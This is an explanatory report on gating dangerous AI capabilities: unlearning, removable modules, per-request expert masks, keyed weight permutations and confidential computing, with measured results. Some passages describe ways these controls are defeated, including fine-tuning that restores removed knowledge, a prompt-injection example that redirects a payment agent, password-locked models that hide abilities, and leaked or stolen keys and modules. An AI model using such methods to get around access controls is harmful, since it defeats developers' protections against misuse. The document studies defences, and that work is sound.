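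When customers can reach a model only through the developer's servers, a simpler option is to give the public an unlearned model and approved users the original, as Li and colleagues proposed in 2024. The developer has to store two models, but approved users lose nothing, and the public model keeps more of its biology knowledge than it would with REX. The case for REX therefore depends largely on whether its removal lasts longer than unlearning under further training.

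### The fine-tuning test

Jin and colleagues trained every model on the same 250 million tokens of general instructions and answers, with the life-science material removed. On Qwen3.5, the REX model's biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the RMU model's rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. REX had the lowest score of all the usable methods in all six experiments. Its worst result was on Intern-S2, where the biology score rose from 29.6% to 55.0% and almost half of the removal was lost.

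The conditions for this training differed between the models, though. The researchers put the copies back into the REX model, trained the whole model, and cut the copies out again before testing it. They trained the models from the nine rival methods as they were. While the copies are attached, the router can send biology-related text to them, so cutting them out also removes much of what the model relearned.

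This is a realistic test of what a developer would do itself, since a model normally needs instruction tuning before release. REX lets the developer do that tuning without bringing back all the dangerous knowledge. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the rival methods, because a developer could finish all other training before unlearning, as Li and colleagues did when they applied their method to models that were already assistants. Jin and colleagues did not test the rival methods in that order.

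An outsider who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, so testing what such a person could do means removing the copies before the training starts.

### Training the public version by itself

Jin and colleagues also ran this experiment, one of several that isolate the parts of their method. They took the public version after the cleanup, left the copies out and trained it on the same 250 million tokens. The table compares the results. Each entry in the third row is the lowest score of any usable rival after the training.

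| Model after 250 million tokens | Qwen3.5, biology | Intern-S2, biology | Gemma 4, biology | Qwen3.5, cyber | Intern-S2, cyber | Gemma 4, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 84.5% | 78.8% | 55.3% | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| RMU | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% | 40.6% | 51.2% | 35.7% |
| Best rival | 76.0% | 75.6% | 60.8% | 40.6% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| REX, trained without the copies | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% | 35.9% | 35.9% | 35.7% |
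| REX, trained with the copies, then cut | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% | 27.3% | 29.8% | 34.0% |

Without the copies, Qwen3.5's biology score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%. Across the three models, training on harmless text brought back about half to two thirds of the biology REX had removed, and a little over a quarter of the cybersecurity. REX still led the best rival on biology by 5 to 13 points, much less than the 19 to 33 points in the headline comparison. The lead disappeared on Gemma 4 and cybersecurity.

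On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the biology scores returned almost exactly to their levels after the copies were cut out and before the cleanup (62.9% and 64.3%). The training seems to have undone the RMU step but not the effect of the excision. Gemma 4 doesn't fit this pattern, since its score stayed well below its level after excision alone.

The excision did make a lasting difference. Jin and colleagues gave the original models only the cleanup and then the same training, and these models scored about 16 points higher on biology than the models that had also lost their copies. Removing the part therefore has an effect that unlearning alone does not, but the part holds too little of the knowledge for its removal to keep a model ignorant of the subject.

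Jin and colleagues claim that only REX keeps the knowledge removed through later fine-tuning. The evidence supports this well for a developer that trains with the copies attached. If someone fine-tunes the public version, REX slows the return of the knowledge but doesn't prevent it. A company that trained the model to answer its customers' billing questions, for example, might restore some of the biology without noticing.

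A deliberate attacker would use biology text, which this training left out. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM against this kind of attack, but Jin and colleagues report no such test of REX. They also don't report training the public version any further after turning it into an assistant. They ran each experiment with a single random seed, so small differences between methods, such as those on Gemma 4 and cybersecurity, could be due to chance.

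## Can authorisation be enforced inside the model for each request?

A server can check the user's authorisation for each request and choose which of the model's weights to use based on the result. Researchers have built two systems of this kind. In the published tests, one never used its restricted weights for an unauthorised request, but those weights gave the model skill at using software tools rather than a dangerous capability. The other targeted dangerous knowledge and barely reduced it.

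Under account-level tiers such as Daybreak's, each customer gets a particular filter setting or model, and REX produces separate versions for the public and for approved users. With a gate inside the model, one running copy can serve approved and unapproved users at the same time.

### Loading only the parts a user may use

Earlier systems used the same idea to protect confidential data. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate adapter for each category of restricted documents. For each question, a program ranks the adapters by relevance and skips any that the user has no right to use. In the paper's hospital example, a cardiologist and a finance employee both ask what an average cardiac visit costs, and only the cardiologist's answer draws on patient records. In a test on pages from 21 websites, Llama 2's perplexity (lower means better at predicting text) was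 2.4 when the program could choose any adapter and 15.2 when it couldn't choose the one trained on the website in question. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with whole experts, which organisations train on their own data and an operator can include or leave out. Leaving out the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks.

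Confidential records are easy to restrict because the shared part of the model was never trained on them. Knowledge of software flaws is harder to restrict, since a model trained on the public internet learns a great deal about them before anyone adds a restricted part. Another problem, which *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, is that separate adapters for each role become expensive to maintain as the number of roles grows.

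### How Policy-Masked Private Experts works

In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) added a gate to two mixture-of-experts models that other organisations had already trained. Their main experiment used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion weights. They added 16 private experts to each of two layers and trained only these additions, using examples of a model calling software tools.

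Normally, the router gives every expert in a layer a score and picks the experts with the highest scores. Huang and Singh add a second number, the mask, before the router picks:

final score of an expert = router's score + mask

The mask is 0 for experts the request may use and minus infinity for all others, so a forbidden expert can never be among the highest-scoring. In these two layers, an approved request can use only the private experts, and an unapproved one only the original public experts. The rest of the model is the same for both.

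The mask depends on a record that the server supplies separately from the prompt, so a user who writes "I am an administrator" does not change the record. The gate also fails closed, because the server grants access only if a particular field in the record is set to the logical value true. If the field is missing, misspelt or set to the text "true", the request gets the public experts.

### Did the private part stay out?

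Huang and Singh claim that their system's private experts do not run without authorisation, that training these experts changes nothing else in the model, and that the experts make the model better at something. Each claim could be true even if the others were false. For example, the gate could work perfectly even if the experts did not improve the model.

The claim about authorisation was tested in 64 scenarios in which the gate might fail. In some, the user told the model to ignore the denial or imitated a system message. In others, the authorisation record was missing or malformed, or the server processed approved and unapproved requests together. The scenarios required 152 access decisions, and no private expert ran in any of the 96 that should have been denials.

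Persuasion unsurprisingly failed, since the prompt never reaches the part of the system that decides. The more useful part of the test looked for programming faults, such as one user's approval being applied to another request in the same batch. Huang and Singh wrote both the system and the scenarios, so the test could miss faults they did not think of. They say others should maintain independent sets of tests.

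They also attached counters directly to the private experts to check the system's own log. Both recorded 11,616 pieces of input.

An adapter failed the same test. Huang and Singh trained one on the same data as the private experts, with almost exactly as many weights, and added a switch that should have turned it off for denied requests. Their counters still recorded 1,225 calls to parts of the adapter during those requests, about 0.04% of the 2.9 million recorded during approved ones.

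These stray calls had no visible effect on the model's ability. On one of the tool-use tests, both designs scored 54.7% when access was denied, so an operator who looked only at the scores would have wrongly concluded that the adapter was off. The finding applies to only one way of building the switch, and a better-built switch might make no stray calls.

Comparing answers is also an unreliable check. With access denied, the model should respond the same way as the original public model. In two of the experiments, its responses matched character for character. In another, 99 of 100 differed from the public model's stored responses, although no private expert had run. Huang and Singh note that processing requests in different batches can cause small numerical differences. An outside inspector would therefore need trustworthy records of which experts ran.

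Training could change only the private experts' 151 million weights, and a digital fingerprint of all the other weights was the same before and after each of three training runs, so the new training went into the private part. It did not remove any knowledge already in the public part.

### Did the private part add ability?

Huang and Singh chose their test questions and method of analysis before seeing any results from the trained experts. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed correctly.

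| Test | Public experts | Private experts | Adapter of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMind, 100 tasks similar to the training data | 56% | 61% | 55% |
| ToolFailBench, 75 tasks from a different source | 50.7% | 72.0% | 70.7% |
| CCTU, 160 sealed tasks with complex constraints | 15.0% | 14.4% | Not reported |
| ToolMind on a second model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 100 tasks | 9% | 36% | Not reported |

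The 5.0-point gain on ToolMind comes from only five tasks, and its statistical significance depends on which significance test is used. The 21.3-point gain on ToolFailBench is much better supported. It was still 18.7 points when three other AI models graded the answers without being told which version had produced them. On the sealed test, which Huang and Singh opened only once, the private experts made no real difference.

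The adapter did almost as well as the private experts on ToolFailBench, so private experts are not clearly a better way to add the skill. Their advantage is that the server can leave them out completely.

None of these tests involved a dangerous capability. ToolMind, for instance, checks whether the model calls the right tools with the right inputs. The public part already had much of the gated skill, since it passed about half of the ToolFailBench tasks without any private expert. Huang and Singh warn operators never to present a denial as proof that a user can't get the ability from the public part.

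This design would suit restricting access to exploit-writing skill that a model gains from extra training. Private experts could in principle hold what GPT-5.6-Cyber learned from the extra training that sets it apart from Sol, so OpenAI could run one shared model instead of two. But unapproved users would still have whatever exploit-writing skill Sol already had. To withhold that too, the developer would need a public part that never learned it. One possible approach is to train the model with GRAM and use the server's record to switch the modules on and off. Huang and Singh did not test this combination.

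### Turning down the rank of a matrix

Instead of adding a restricted part, a developer can reduce how much of the existing model a user may use. Rauba and colleagues do this by changing the matrices, the tables of weights by which the model multiplies its internal state. They rebuild a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each a is a row of trained numbers and each b is a column of them. The privilege level, g, is the number of pieces in use, which sets the matrix's maximum rank. At the highest level, the sum closely approximates the original matrix. Lowering g drops pieces from the end, so the levels are nested and each one uses only pieces that the higher levels also use.

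Removing parts of a finished model without further training can ruin it. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model so that it works at every level. Each training step uses the highest level and one lower level chosen at random.

A model with 1 billion weights judged whether the brackets in a string matched. Its accuracy fell gradually as the researchers lowered the level, and fell most on the hardest strings. In a model with half a billion weights, some settings lowered scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while largely preserving scores in other subjects. The researchers acknowledge that clever prompting or fine-tuning may recover what these settings suppress.

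Some of the proposed rules for choosing the level are unrelated to authorisation. One starts low and raises the level when the model is uncertain, so that easy requests use less of the model. If a developer used this rule as a security control, an attacker could get more capability by asking a harder question, so a gate has to set the level according to who the user is.

### One profile for each user

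Vanagas and colleagues do tie the levels to the user, which they call capability-gated deployment. They set a separate level at each of 84 points in the model, instead of one level for the whole model. Each point has ten possible levels, which gives 10⁸⁴ combinations. For each request, a gateway identifies the user, and the server applies that user's set of levels while the model runs.

The hard part is finding a profile that removes one subject and spares the rest. There are too many combinations to try them all, so a search program measures the effect of changes at single points and then combines the promising ones. It favours profiles that lower scores on the WMDP test of dangerous knowledge, penalises those that lower scores in ordinary subjects, and limits any rise in perplexity to 10%.

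The process takes little compute for a small model. For Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights, it took about 45 hours in total, using one graphics processor at a time. About half of that was the initial fine-tuning, which the developer does only once. Adding a user with new restrictions requires only a new search.

### Two users who pool their answers

Suppose a developer bars a security tester from biology and a virologist from cybersecurity. The simplified model below has two points, each with a level from 1 to 10. Restricting biology lowers the level at point A, and restricting cybersecurity lowers the level at point B.

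| User | Level at point A | Level at point B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody barred (the full model) | 10 | 10 |
| Security tester, barred from biology | 3 | 10 |
| Virologist, barred from cybersecurity | 10 | 4 |
| Tester and virologist pooling their answers | 10 | 10 |
| One user barred from both | 3 | 4 |

If the tester and the virologist work together, they can send each question to whichever of them has the better model for it. Vanagas and colleagues judge what a group can do by taking the higher level at each point, which here gives the full model. The same happened in their experiment, because the biology and cybersecurity profiles for Qwen3-1.7B lowered the levels at different points.

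The pair can't run the model with both levels at 10, so a task that needs both subjects in a single answer might still be harder for them than for someone with the full model. But the tester can get an answer about viruses by asking the virologist, and no setting inside the model prevents that.

Vanagas and colleagues set a weaker requirement for groups, that pooling must not give them access to a subject from which every member is barred. The developer can help meet it by using the same biology restriction for everyone barred from biology. If all the members have level 3 at point A, the highest level in the group is still 3. If the developer instead ran a new search for each user and found different restrictions at different points, pooling could cancel them.

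A user barred from both subjects gets the lower level at each point. This user should lose at least as much biology ability as the tester and at least as much cybersecurity ability as the virologist, and may also lose other abilities that neither lost.

### Results on new questions

Vanagas and colleagues split every test in half before they began. They ran the search on one half and looked at the other only once, at the end. The table shows how many percentage points each profile took off Qwen3-1.7B's WMDP scores. A minus sign means the score rose. The last column compares each profile's perplexity with the full model's.

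| Profile | Biology, search half | Biology, new questions | Cyber, search half | Cyber, new questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barred from biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.09× |
| Barred from cybersecurity | 1.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 | −1.0 | 1.12× |
| Barred from both | 8.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.22× |
| Two users pooling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00× |

On new questions, the biology profile had only about half the effect it had during the search. A chemistry profile's effect fell from 16.0 points to 5.3, and the cybersecurity profile made the model slightly better at cybersecurity. The search tries many profiles and keeps the best, so it tends to pick some that did well by chance on the questions it used. A developer that reported only the search results would greatly overstate how well its gate works.

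Even the effects that remain are small. The full model answered about 65% of the new biology questions correctly, and a user barred from biology would still get correct answers to about 61%. Guessing gives 25%. The cybersecurity profile lowered the biology score by the same 3.8 points as the biology profile, so the biology restriction was not specific to biology on new questions.

SmolLM2, a model of the same size from another developer, gave similar results. The biology profile lowered the biology score by 10.1 points on the search half and 6.1 on new questions, while the chemistry profile raised the chemistry score by 4.1 points on new questions. No cybersecurity profile stayed within the perplexity limit in either model.

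The profiles seem mostly to remove the knowledge they suppress, rather than just filter it from the answers. A pure filter would open a gap between the model's answers and what a probe can read from its internal state. On new questions, the biology profile opened only 13% of that gap, and the other two profiles opened less. This result applies only to the simple kind of probe that Vanagas and colleagues used. Because the profiles suppressed so little, the probe could still read most of the knowledge.

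### When harmless restrictions add up

Vanagas and colleagues prove that adding a restriction can't weaken an existing one, provided that lowering a level never raises the model's score. That condition isn't strictly true, since lowering a level raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 measurements at single points. On new questions, though, adding a restriction never restored more than 2.4 points of what an existing one had suppressed, and none of these reversals was statistically significant. So although the restrictions were weak, they tended to hold when combined.

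Ordinary usefulness has no such guarantee. In SmolLM2, none of the three restrictions alone changed the average score in philosophy, history, law and economics by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points.

Two restrictions that each look harmless in testing can do serious damage together. A model chooses the answer it scores highest. Suppose the right answer leads by 5, and each restriction reduces that lead by 3. With either restriction alone, the right answer still leads by 2, so the model gets the question right. With both, it trails by 1 and the model gets the question wrong. If every question were like this one, neither restriction alone would lower the model's test score, but the two together would reduce it to zero. Vanagas and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that testing restrictions separately can't put any useful limit on the damage from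 combining them.

A developer therefore has to test every combination it plans to use. Three restrictions can be combined in only a few ways, but a service with many sensitive subjects and kinds of customer could need a great many tests. GRAM's core has an advantage here because it learns from the start to work without the modules, whereas a profile found by search removes parts that the finished model was using.

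### What has to be trusted

Both systems assume that the attacker can only send requests. The guarantee that private experts stay off also depends on several parts outside the experts. This table lists those parts, based on Huang and Singh's list, with an example of how each could fail.

| Trusted part | A failure that would defeat the gate |
|---|---|
| Identity service | It mistakes an attacker for an approved user |
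| Access policy and the code that turns it into a mask | A fault turns a missing approval into permission |
| Routing code | It applies one user's mask to another user's request |
| Model files and the signed records that identify them | Someone substitutes a version without the gate |
| Caches | An unapproved request reuses work from an approved one |
| Audit records | They fail to show that a private expert ran |
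| Host computer | An intruder with full control changes any of the other parts |

The least obvious item is the cache, where a server stores some of the model's calculations on the earlier part of a conversation to avoid repeating them. If private experts helped produce those calculations, an unapproved request that reused them could benefit from the experts even if none ran for that request. Huang and Singh label each cache with the access decision under which it was created, and their server does not reuse it under a different decision.

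They did not study side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a request takes or how much memory it uses. These could reveal something about the private experts' activity to someone without access to those experts.

Security depends mostly on who controls the host, because they can switch the mask off or copy the files. An approval check in front of an ordinary model has the same weakness. Protecting copied files would require a different method, such as keeping the weights in the wrong arrangement unless a key is supplied. Moving the gate inside the model has the narrower benefit of stopping users from running the private experts, even if they talk the model out of its refusals or word a request so that a filter misses it.

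### Tools need their own authorisation

Many models now act as agents, using tools such as web browsers, payment systems and network scanners. A model with its private experts switched off can still do damage if it has a powerful tool. Huang and Singh's guarantee does not cover tools, and they say that each tool needs its own check.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues that limiting which tools an agent has is not enough. Suppose an agent that may make payments reads a web page with hidden instructions to replace the merchant's account number with an attacker's. The payment tool is on the agent's list of allowed tools, so checking the list would not stop the payment. The paper's system checks every call, including the account number, against rules that the operator wrote. The model can't write or extend these rules, because the hidden instructions could then corrupt them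 too.

*AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that issues a signed, short-lived permission for each approved action. The permission covers only that action, on one resource, in one session and for a limited number of uses. A separate gateway checks it before passing the call to the tool. For example, a security tester's permission could cover scans of one client's network for one afternoon. Unlike a general credential, it would be tied to a network whose owner had agreed to the test.

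These checks control what an agent does through the gateway, whereas private experts and privilege levels control what the model can work out. A developer worried about exploits needs both, because a user can get an exploit from the model as text and run it on a computer that no gateway covers.

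## Can a gate hold when outsiders have the model's weights?

Most gates stop working once outsiders have the model's weights, because they depend on a server that outsiders no longer need. A developer can still withhold a dangerous capability by leaving it out of the files, although someone may be able to train it back in. Researchers have also built small models with extra abilities locked inside the published files. The lock held when they tried to extract the hidden knowledge, but they did not test it on a dangerous capability.

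Someone who runs downloaded or stolen weights on their own computer can bypass the approval check and the filter, and can fine-tune the refusals away. Moving the gate inside the model doesn't help if code outside the weights controls it, as with the mask on Huang and Singh's private experts. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* points out that the privilege levels Rauba and colleagues designed don't offer protection after release either.

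A developer publishing the weights of a model that can write exploits can release the exploit-writing part in a form that doesn't work without a key, or withhold that part.

### Passwords in the prompt

Early locks used a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, one model with 7 billion weights wrote code like a model with 1 billion.

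Greenblatt and colleagues used the password to study safety testing, not to control access. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but testers may fail to bring out an ability that a model has. The researchers wanted models with a known hidden ability so that they could check whether fine-tuning would reveal it. It usually did, so fine-tuning can help testers, but a password is unlikely to stop someone who can fine-tune the model.

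Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, proposed a password for controlling access, so that a licensed doctor, for instance, could get drug information that the model refuses to give the public. Their key is a string of ten random tokens in the system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before the user's message. They trained the model to answer restricted questions in detail if the key was present and refuse them if it was not. It answered unrestricted questions either way.

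They tested this on three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. One test restricted medical questions, taken from an online forum where patients write to doctors. The models chose correctly between answering and refusing at least 99.7% of the time. In the other test, they taught the models about 200 invented authors, then restricted questions about 20 of them. Accuracy was somewhat lower, at 95% to 98%, probably because a question about a restricted author looks just like a question about any other.

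Liu and colleagues tried ten random incorrect keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every restricted question. When an attacker has the weights, further training is a greater danger than guessing. A password in the prompt proved weak because the ability stays intact in the weights, and further training can bring it out without the password.

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) combines a key of this kind with scrambling of the model's internal state. It assumes that the attacker does not control a secret on the server. That is reasonable for a hosted model, but someone who runs the model on their own computer controls the server.

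### A key that rearranges the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (Mila, McGill University and ServiceNow, June 2026) proposes Tiered Language Models, which instead build the gate into the arrangement of the weights.

The key is a list of swaps, each between two neurons in different layers or between two parts of the attention mechanism, called heads. In a test model with 650 million weights, the key swapped 2,742 pairs of neurons and 5 pairs of attention heads, about 5% of the weights in total. Swapping doesn't change the values of the weights, but a neuron that moves from layer 3 to layer 9 receives different inputs and passes its result to a different part of the network, so the model calculates something else. Anyone can run the file as it stands, which gives the public model, but the keyed model exists only after someone makes the swaps.

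A developer can't add such a lock to a finished model, because both arrangements have to be part of the training from the beginning. When the researchers randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary model, its score on the MMLU exam fell from 74.7% to 50.8%.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model trains on ordinary public text in both its public and keyed arrangements. Only the keyed model's errors adjust the weights that the key moves, while errors from both models count equally in adjusting all the other weights. The public model therefore comes to rely mostly on those other weights, which makes it less sensitive to the second stage.

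In the second stage, the developer applies the key and trains the keyed model on private material. Only the movable weights change. They are still part of the public model, though, in their original positions, so the training also penalises any change in what the public model predicts. Apart from a minor technical term, it minimises this sum:

loss = keyed model's error on private text + 0.1 × change in the public model's predictions on public text

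The new ability ends up in weights that everyone can download, but that do something useful with it only in the secret arrangement.

The lock covers only what the second stage adds. Both models learn from the same public text in the first stage, so if that text includes papers on dangerous viruses, the public model learns from them too. A developer would still have to filter the dangerous material out of the first stage and save it for the second, much as when training adapters.

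### Spanish, instructions and 400 invented people

The researchers trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights and gave the keyed versions three kinds of private ability.

| Private training | Weights in the model | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens of Spanish text | 650 million | Predicts Spanish better and better; English stays stable | No improvement in Spanish; English stays stable |
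| Examples of following instructions | 650 million | Win rate rises from about 50% to above 85% | Win rate falls to about 15% |
| Biographies of 400 invented people | 180 million | Recalls all the facts | Recalls none |

In one example, the keyed model wrote clearly better Spanish than the public model, though neither gave a good answer. Given the Spanish for "The capital of Spain is", the public model repeated fragments containing the word for "Spanish", while the keyed model continued, in good Spanish, that it was one of the cities in the province of Madrid.

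Another AI model judged the answers to the instructions. The public model's fall to 15% probably doesn't mean it was damaged. Its ability to predict English text barely changed, and the two win rates add up to about 100%, as they would if the judge was comparing the two models with each other.

Each invented person had an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. Given three of these facts, the model had to supply the fourth. This is the cleanest of the three tests because nobody could work out the answer from general knowledge.

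Training both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the computation, whereas training the keyed arrangement at only one step in 20 adds about 5%. In a model with 180 million weights, the lighter training taught the keyed version Spanish almost as well as the full training did, and the public version still didn't learn it. The public model also needs about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to predict text equally well. The attacks described in the paper appear to have used models that trained both arrangements at every step, so it's less certain how well models with the lighter training resist them.

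### Attacks on the lock

The main attack assumed someone who has the published weights and half of the private data but no key. The researchers fine-tuned the public model on 200 of the biographies and then asked it about the other 200. It got none of them right, even after 100 passes through the training half. A model that had never seen any of the biographies also got none right.

Unlearning did much worse in Deeb and Roger's similar test, where most of the supposedly forgotten facts came back. The two tests used different models and facts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a secret arrangement hides knowledge better than unlearning does.

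Locking away knowledge doesn't stop anyone from teaching the model something new. The public model memorised the 200 biographies it was shown about as fast as an ordinary model did. An attacker who wants the model to know virology can train it on published papers and ignore the locked copy of the knowledge. Biographies also make the attacker's task unusually hard, because a model can't infer one person's salary from another's. Facts about viruses are related, so a model that learns some of them can work out others.

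The researchers also tested what happens when part of the key leaks. They applied random portions of the key and asked the model for the private facts, averaging over 100 attempts for each portion. Accuracy stayed near zero until they applied more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply. They ran this test only on the biographies, so a broader skill such as Spanish might return more gradually.

Private training leaves traces in the files. Movable neurons tend to have smaller weights, and a simple ranking by size identified the movable parts with an F1 score of about 54%. (F1 counts both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100%.) The researchers gave this method an advantage by supplying the number of movable parts. An attacker who knows which parts move must still work out which ones swap with each other, and the number of possibilities is enormous.

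A large number of possibilities does not make a lock secure if there is a shortcut. The paper offers no cryptographic proof that rules one out, and it says that a determined attacker with a lot of computing power could try methods that the researchers did not. This matters more for published weights than for a hosted service, because a company that runs its own server can notice an attack and respond, while people who have downloaded the weights can work on them for years undetected.

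The researchers used Spanish, instructions and biographies as stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, which they could not test in models this small. The ability to write exploits might be harder to lock, because it draws on ordinary coding skill that the public model would have with or without the key.

### When the key leaks

The paper presents the small size of the keys as an advantage. It estimates that a key for a model with 100 billion weights could take up as little as 266 kilobytes, compared with 1.9 gigabytes for an adapter that does a similar job. A developer can therefore give an approved laboratory access by sending it a very small file, but an employee of the laboratory can pass that file on just as easily.

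A developer can't revoke a leaked key once the weights are published, because the key will always unlock the copies people have downloaded. The developer could publish a new version with a new key, but this would not affect the old copies. OpenAI, by contrast, can withdraw a customer's approval and refuse the next request. Liu and colleagues listed the fixed key as a limitation of SudoLM, because credentials may need frequent updates.

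Everyone with the same level of access has the same key. A developer that finds the key on a public forum can't use it to identify who leaked it, and can't shut out one dishonest user without shutting out the honest ones.

The design can have several levels. In one experiment, a model with 180 million weights had three keys, which added German, then Turkish, then Spanish. Each level includes the ones below it, so a user with Spanish also has German and Turkish, and a leak from that user would unlock all three. This suits an organisation with ranked clearances, but not a developer that wants to give a virologist access to biology but not cybersecurity, and a security tester the reverse.

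### Leaving the module out

GRAM trains a dangerous subject, such as virology, into its own module, which the developer could delete before publishing the model. Roland and colleagues suggest this for open-weight releases. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users and give everyone else the files without the module.

Because the public files don't contain the module, attackers can't unlock it, even with methods invented years from now. The developer also doesn't have to trust a new locking method that has had little outside testing. The files still contain whatever the shared weights learned about virology, which was about as little as data filtering leaves with GRAM, but much more with REX.

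Withholding the module leaves attackers two ways to get the capability back. One is to teach it to the model again from outside material, using far more text than Roland and colleagues used in their fine-tuning test. An attacker who can afford the training may recover a good part of the dangerous knowledge if it is in published papers, but will have much less to train on if the developer's module learned from data that nobody else has.

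The other way is to steal the module. In the GRAM model with 800 million weights, each module had 49 million weights, which would take up about 100 megabytes in a common format. A module works only with the core it was trained with, so publishing that core makes the module more valuable to steal. One successful theft could turn every downloaded copy into the full model, and the developer could not undo it.

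Thieves who break into the developer's servers may get both the core and the modules. Storing the modules elsewhere helps, but a module that serves approved users has to be on a machine that runs the model. Approved users who want to run the model themselves need their own copy of the module, and then all of them have to keep it secret.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* objects that holding parts back goes against the purpose of publishing weights and prevents outside research on how the private abilities work. The objection has some force against a company that publishes most of a model and keeps the best part for itself. It is a weaker argument for the lock, because researchers without the key have the keyed model's weights but not the order in which to use them, so they can't run it either.

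For a dangerous capability, withholding is the better choice. Both methods fail if an insider leaks the secret, but a locked file also fails if someone breaks the lock, and by then everyone already has the file containing the capability. A lock makes more sense for something like a company's licensed data, where a leak would cost money and the convenience of a single file may be worth the risk.

### Weights that only approved hardware can decrypt

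Developers can also let a model leave their servers without letting anyone read its weights. They encrypt them and release the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. This technique, called confidential computing, uses processors that keep a program's memory encrypted and isolated from everything else on the computer.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes how this could work for Claude. The stored weights are encrypted, so a thief who copied the files could not use them without the key. A security chip measures each stage of the machine's startup and produces a digital fingerprint, and a key server sends the key only if the fingerprint matches the expected one. A small program called the loader then decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips. The loader accepts only code that several engineers have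 reviewed. The rest of the system, which changes more often, has no access to the decrypted weights.

Anthropic called this early research. Not all AI chips supported confidential computing, so the design relied partly on data centre operators to keep the machines physically secure. The design could also support a separate authorisation. Anthropic was considering letting other parties check the code and run their own key servers, and possibly requiring a safety classifier's signature before the model would run.

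NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* applies the same idea to customers' own computers. The model's developer sends an encrypted copy, and the customer's machine gets the key after passing the check. The customer can run the model but can't read the weights. Google Cloud offers Gemini models in customers' own data centres on NVIDIA hardware with confidential computing. A security firm that wants to keep its clients' code on site could use an exploit-writing model this way without holding weights that an employee could copy.

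The slowdown seems tolerable. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4% to 7% drop in how fast a model could process text. Computing on encrypted numbers would avoid the need to trust special hardware, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes these methods as still too inefficient for large language models.

Access is also easier to withdraw than with a permutation key, because the developer can refuse to release the decryption key the next time the machine starts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes tamper-proof chips that could restrict weights to specific devices and require a current licence. If the issuer learned that such chips had reached unauthorised users, it could disable them by not renewing the licence, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). *The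 Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that full control built into the chip is not yet available for most hardware.

Encryption of this kind protects only weights that the developer has kept secret, so it can't help if a model's readable weights are already public. It also controls where the model runs but not what people ask it, so the security firm's dishonest employee could still request an exploit unless the approved software includes a gate that checks who is asking.

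## Which dangerous capabilities can be separated from general ability?

Developers can separate specialised knowledge, such as details of particular viruses, fairly well from the rest of what a model learns. Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws looks much harder to separate, because it seems to come largely from general ability in coding and reasoning. This is the hardest scientific objection to removable modules, since developers can remove a capability only if training has kept it separate from the others.

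### Facts and skills

One of the WMDP biology questions is about which mutations appeared consistently when H5N1 bird flu spread through the air in a mammalian model. Nobody could work out the answer from general principles, so a model must have learned it from its training data, probably from one of a small number of papers. If a developer leaves those papers out, the model can only guess.

The ability to find software flaws is hard to separate from general programming ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, helped find a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. V8's compiler skipped a safety check when it converted values to integers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program used this number to look up an item in a list, the compiler could wrongly assume that the number was within range and omit the usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory outside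 the list. According to OpenAI, this kind of research involves forming and testing hypotheses about a large, unfamiliar body of code. A compiler engineer needs the same abilities to fix the flaw, and they don't come from any small set of training documents.

Researchers call abilities entangled when the dangerous part is hard to remove without losing the useful part. Roland and colleagues list entanglement as the first limitation of GRAM, and their blog post asks whether it could make data filtering infeasible too. If filtering out the dangerous part removes too much of the useful part, a module that imitates filtering perfectly has the same problem.

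Some dangerous ability in biology, like that in cybersecurity, may come from general reasoning skills rather than specific facts, so a filter on virology papers might not remove it. For example, Anthropic's Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at a virology task without specific training for it.

### A model that never read about pathogens

Data filtering is the natural test of which capabilities can be separated, because GRAM did about as well as filtering when every document had a label. The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, slightly more than the largest GRAM model, on 550 billion tokens each.

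Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any training document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on biology close to what a weapon-maker would need. The second ran the flagged documents through a small classifier trained on about 198,000 examples. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase.

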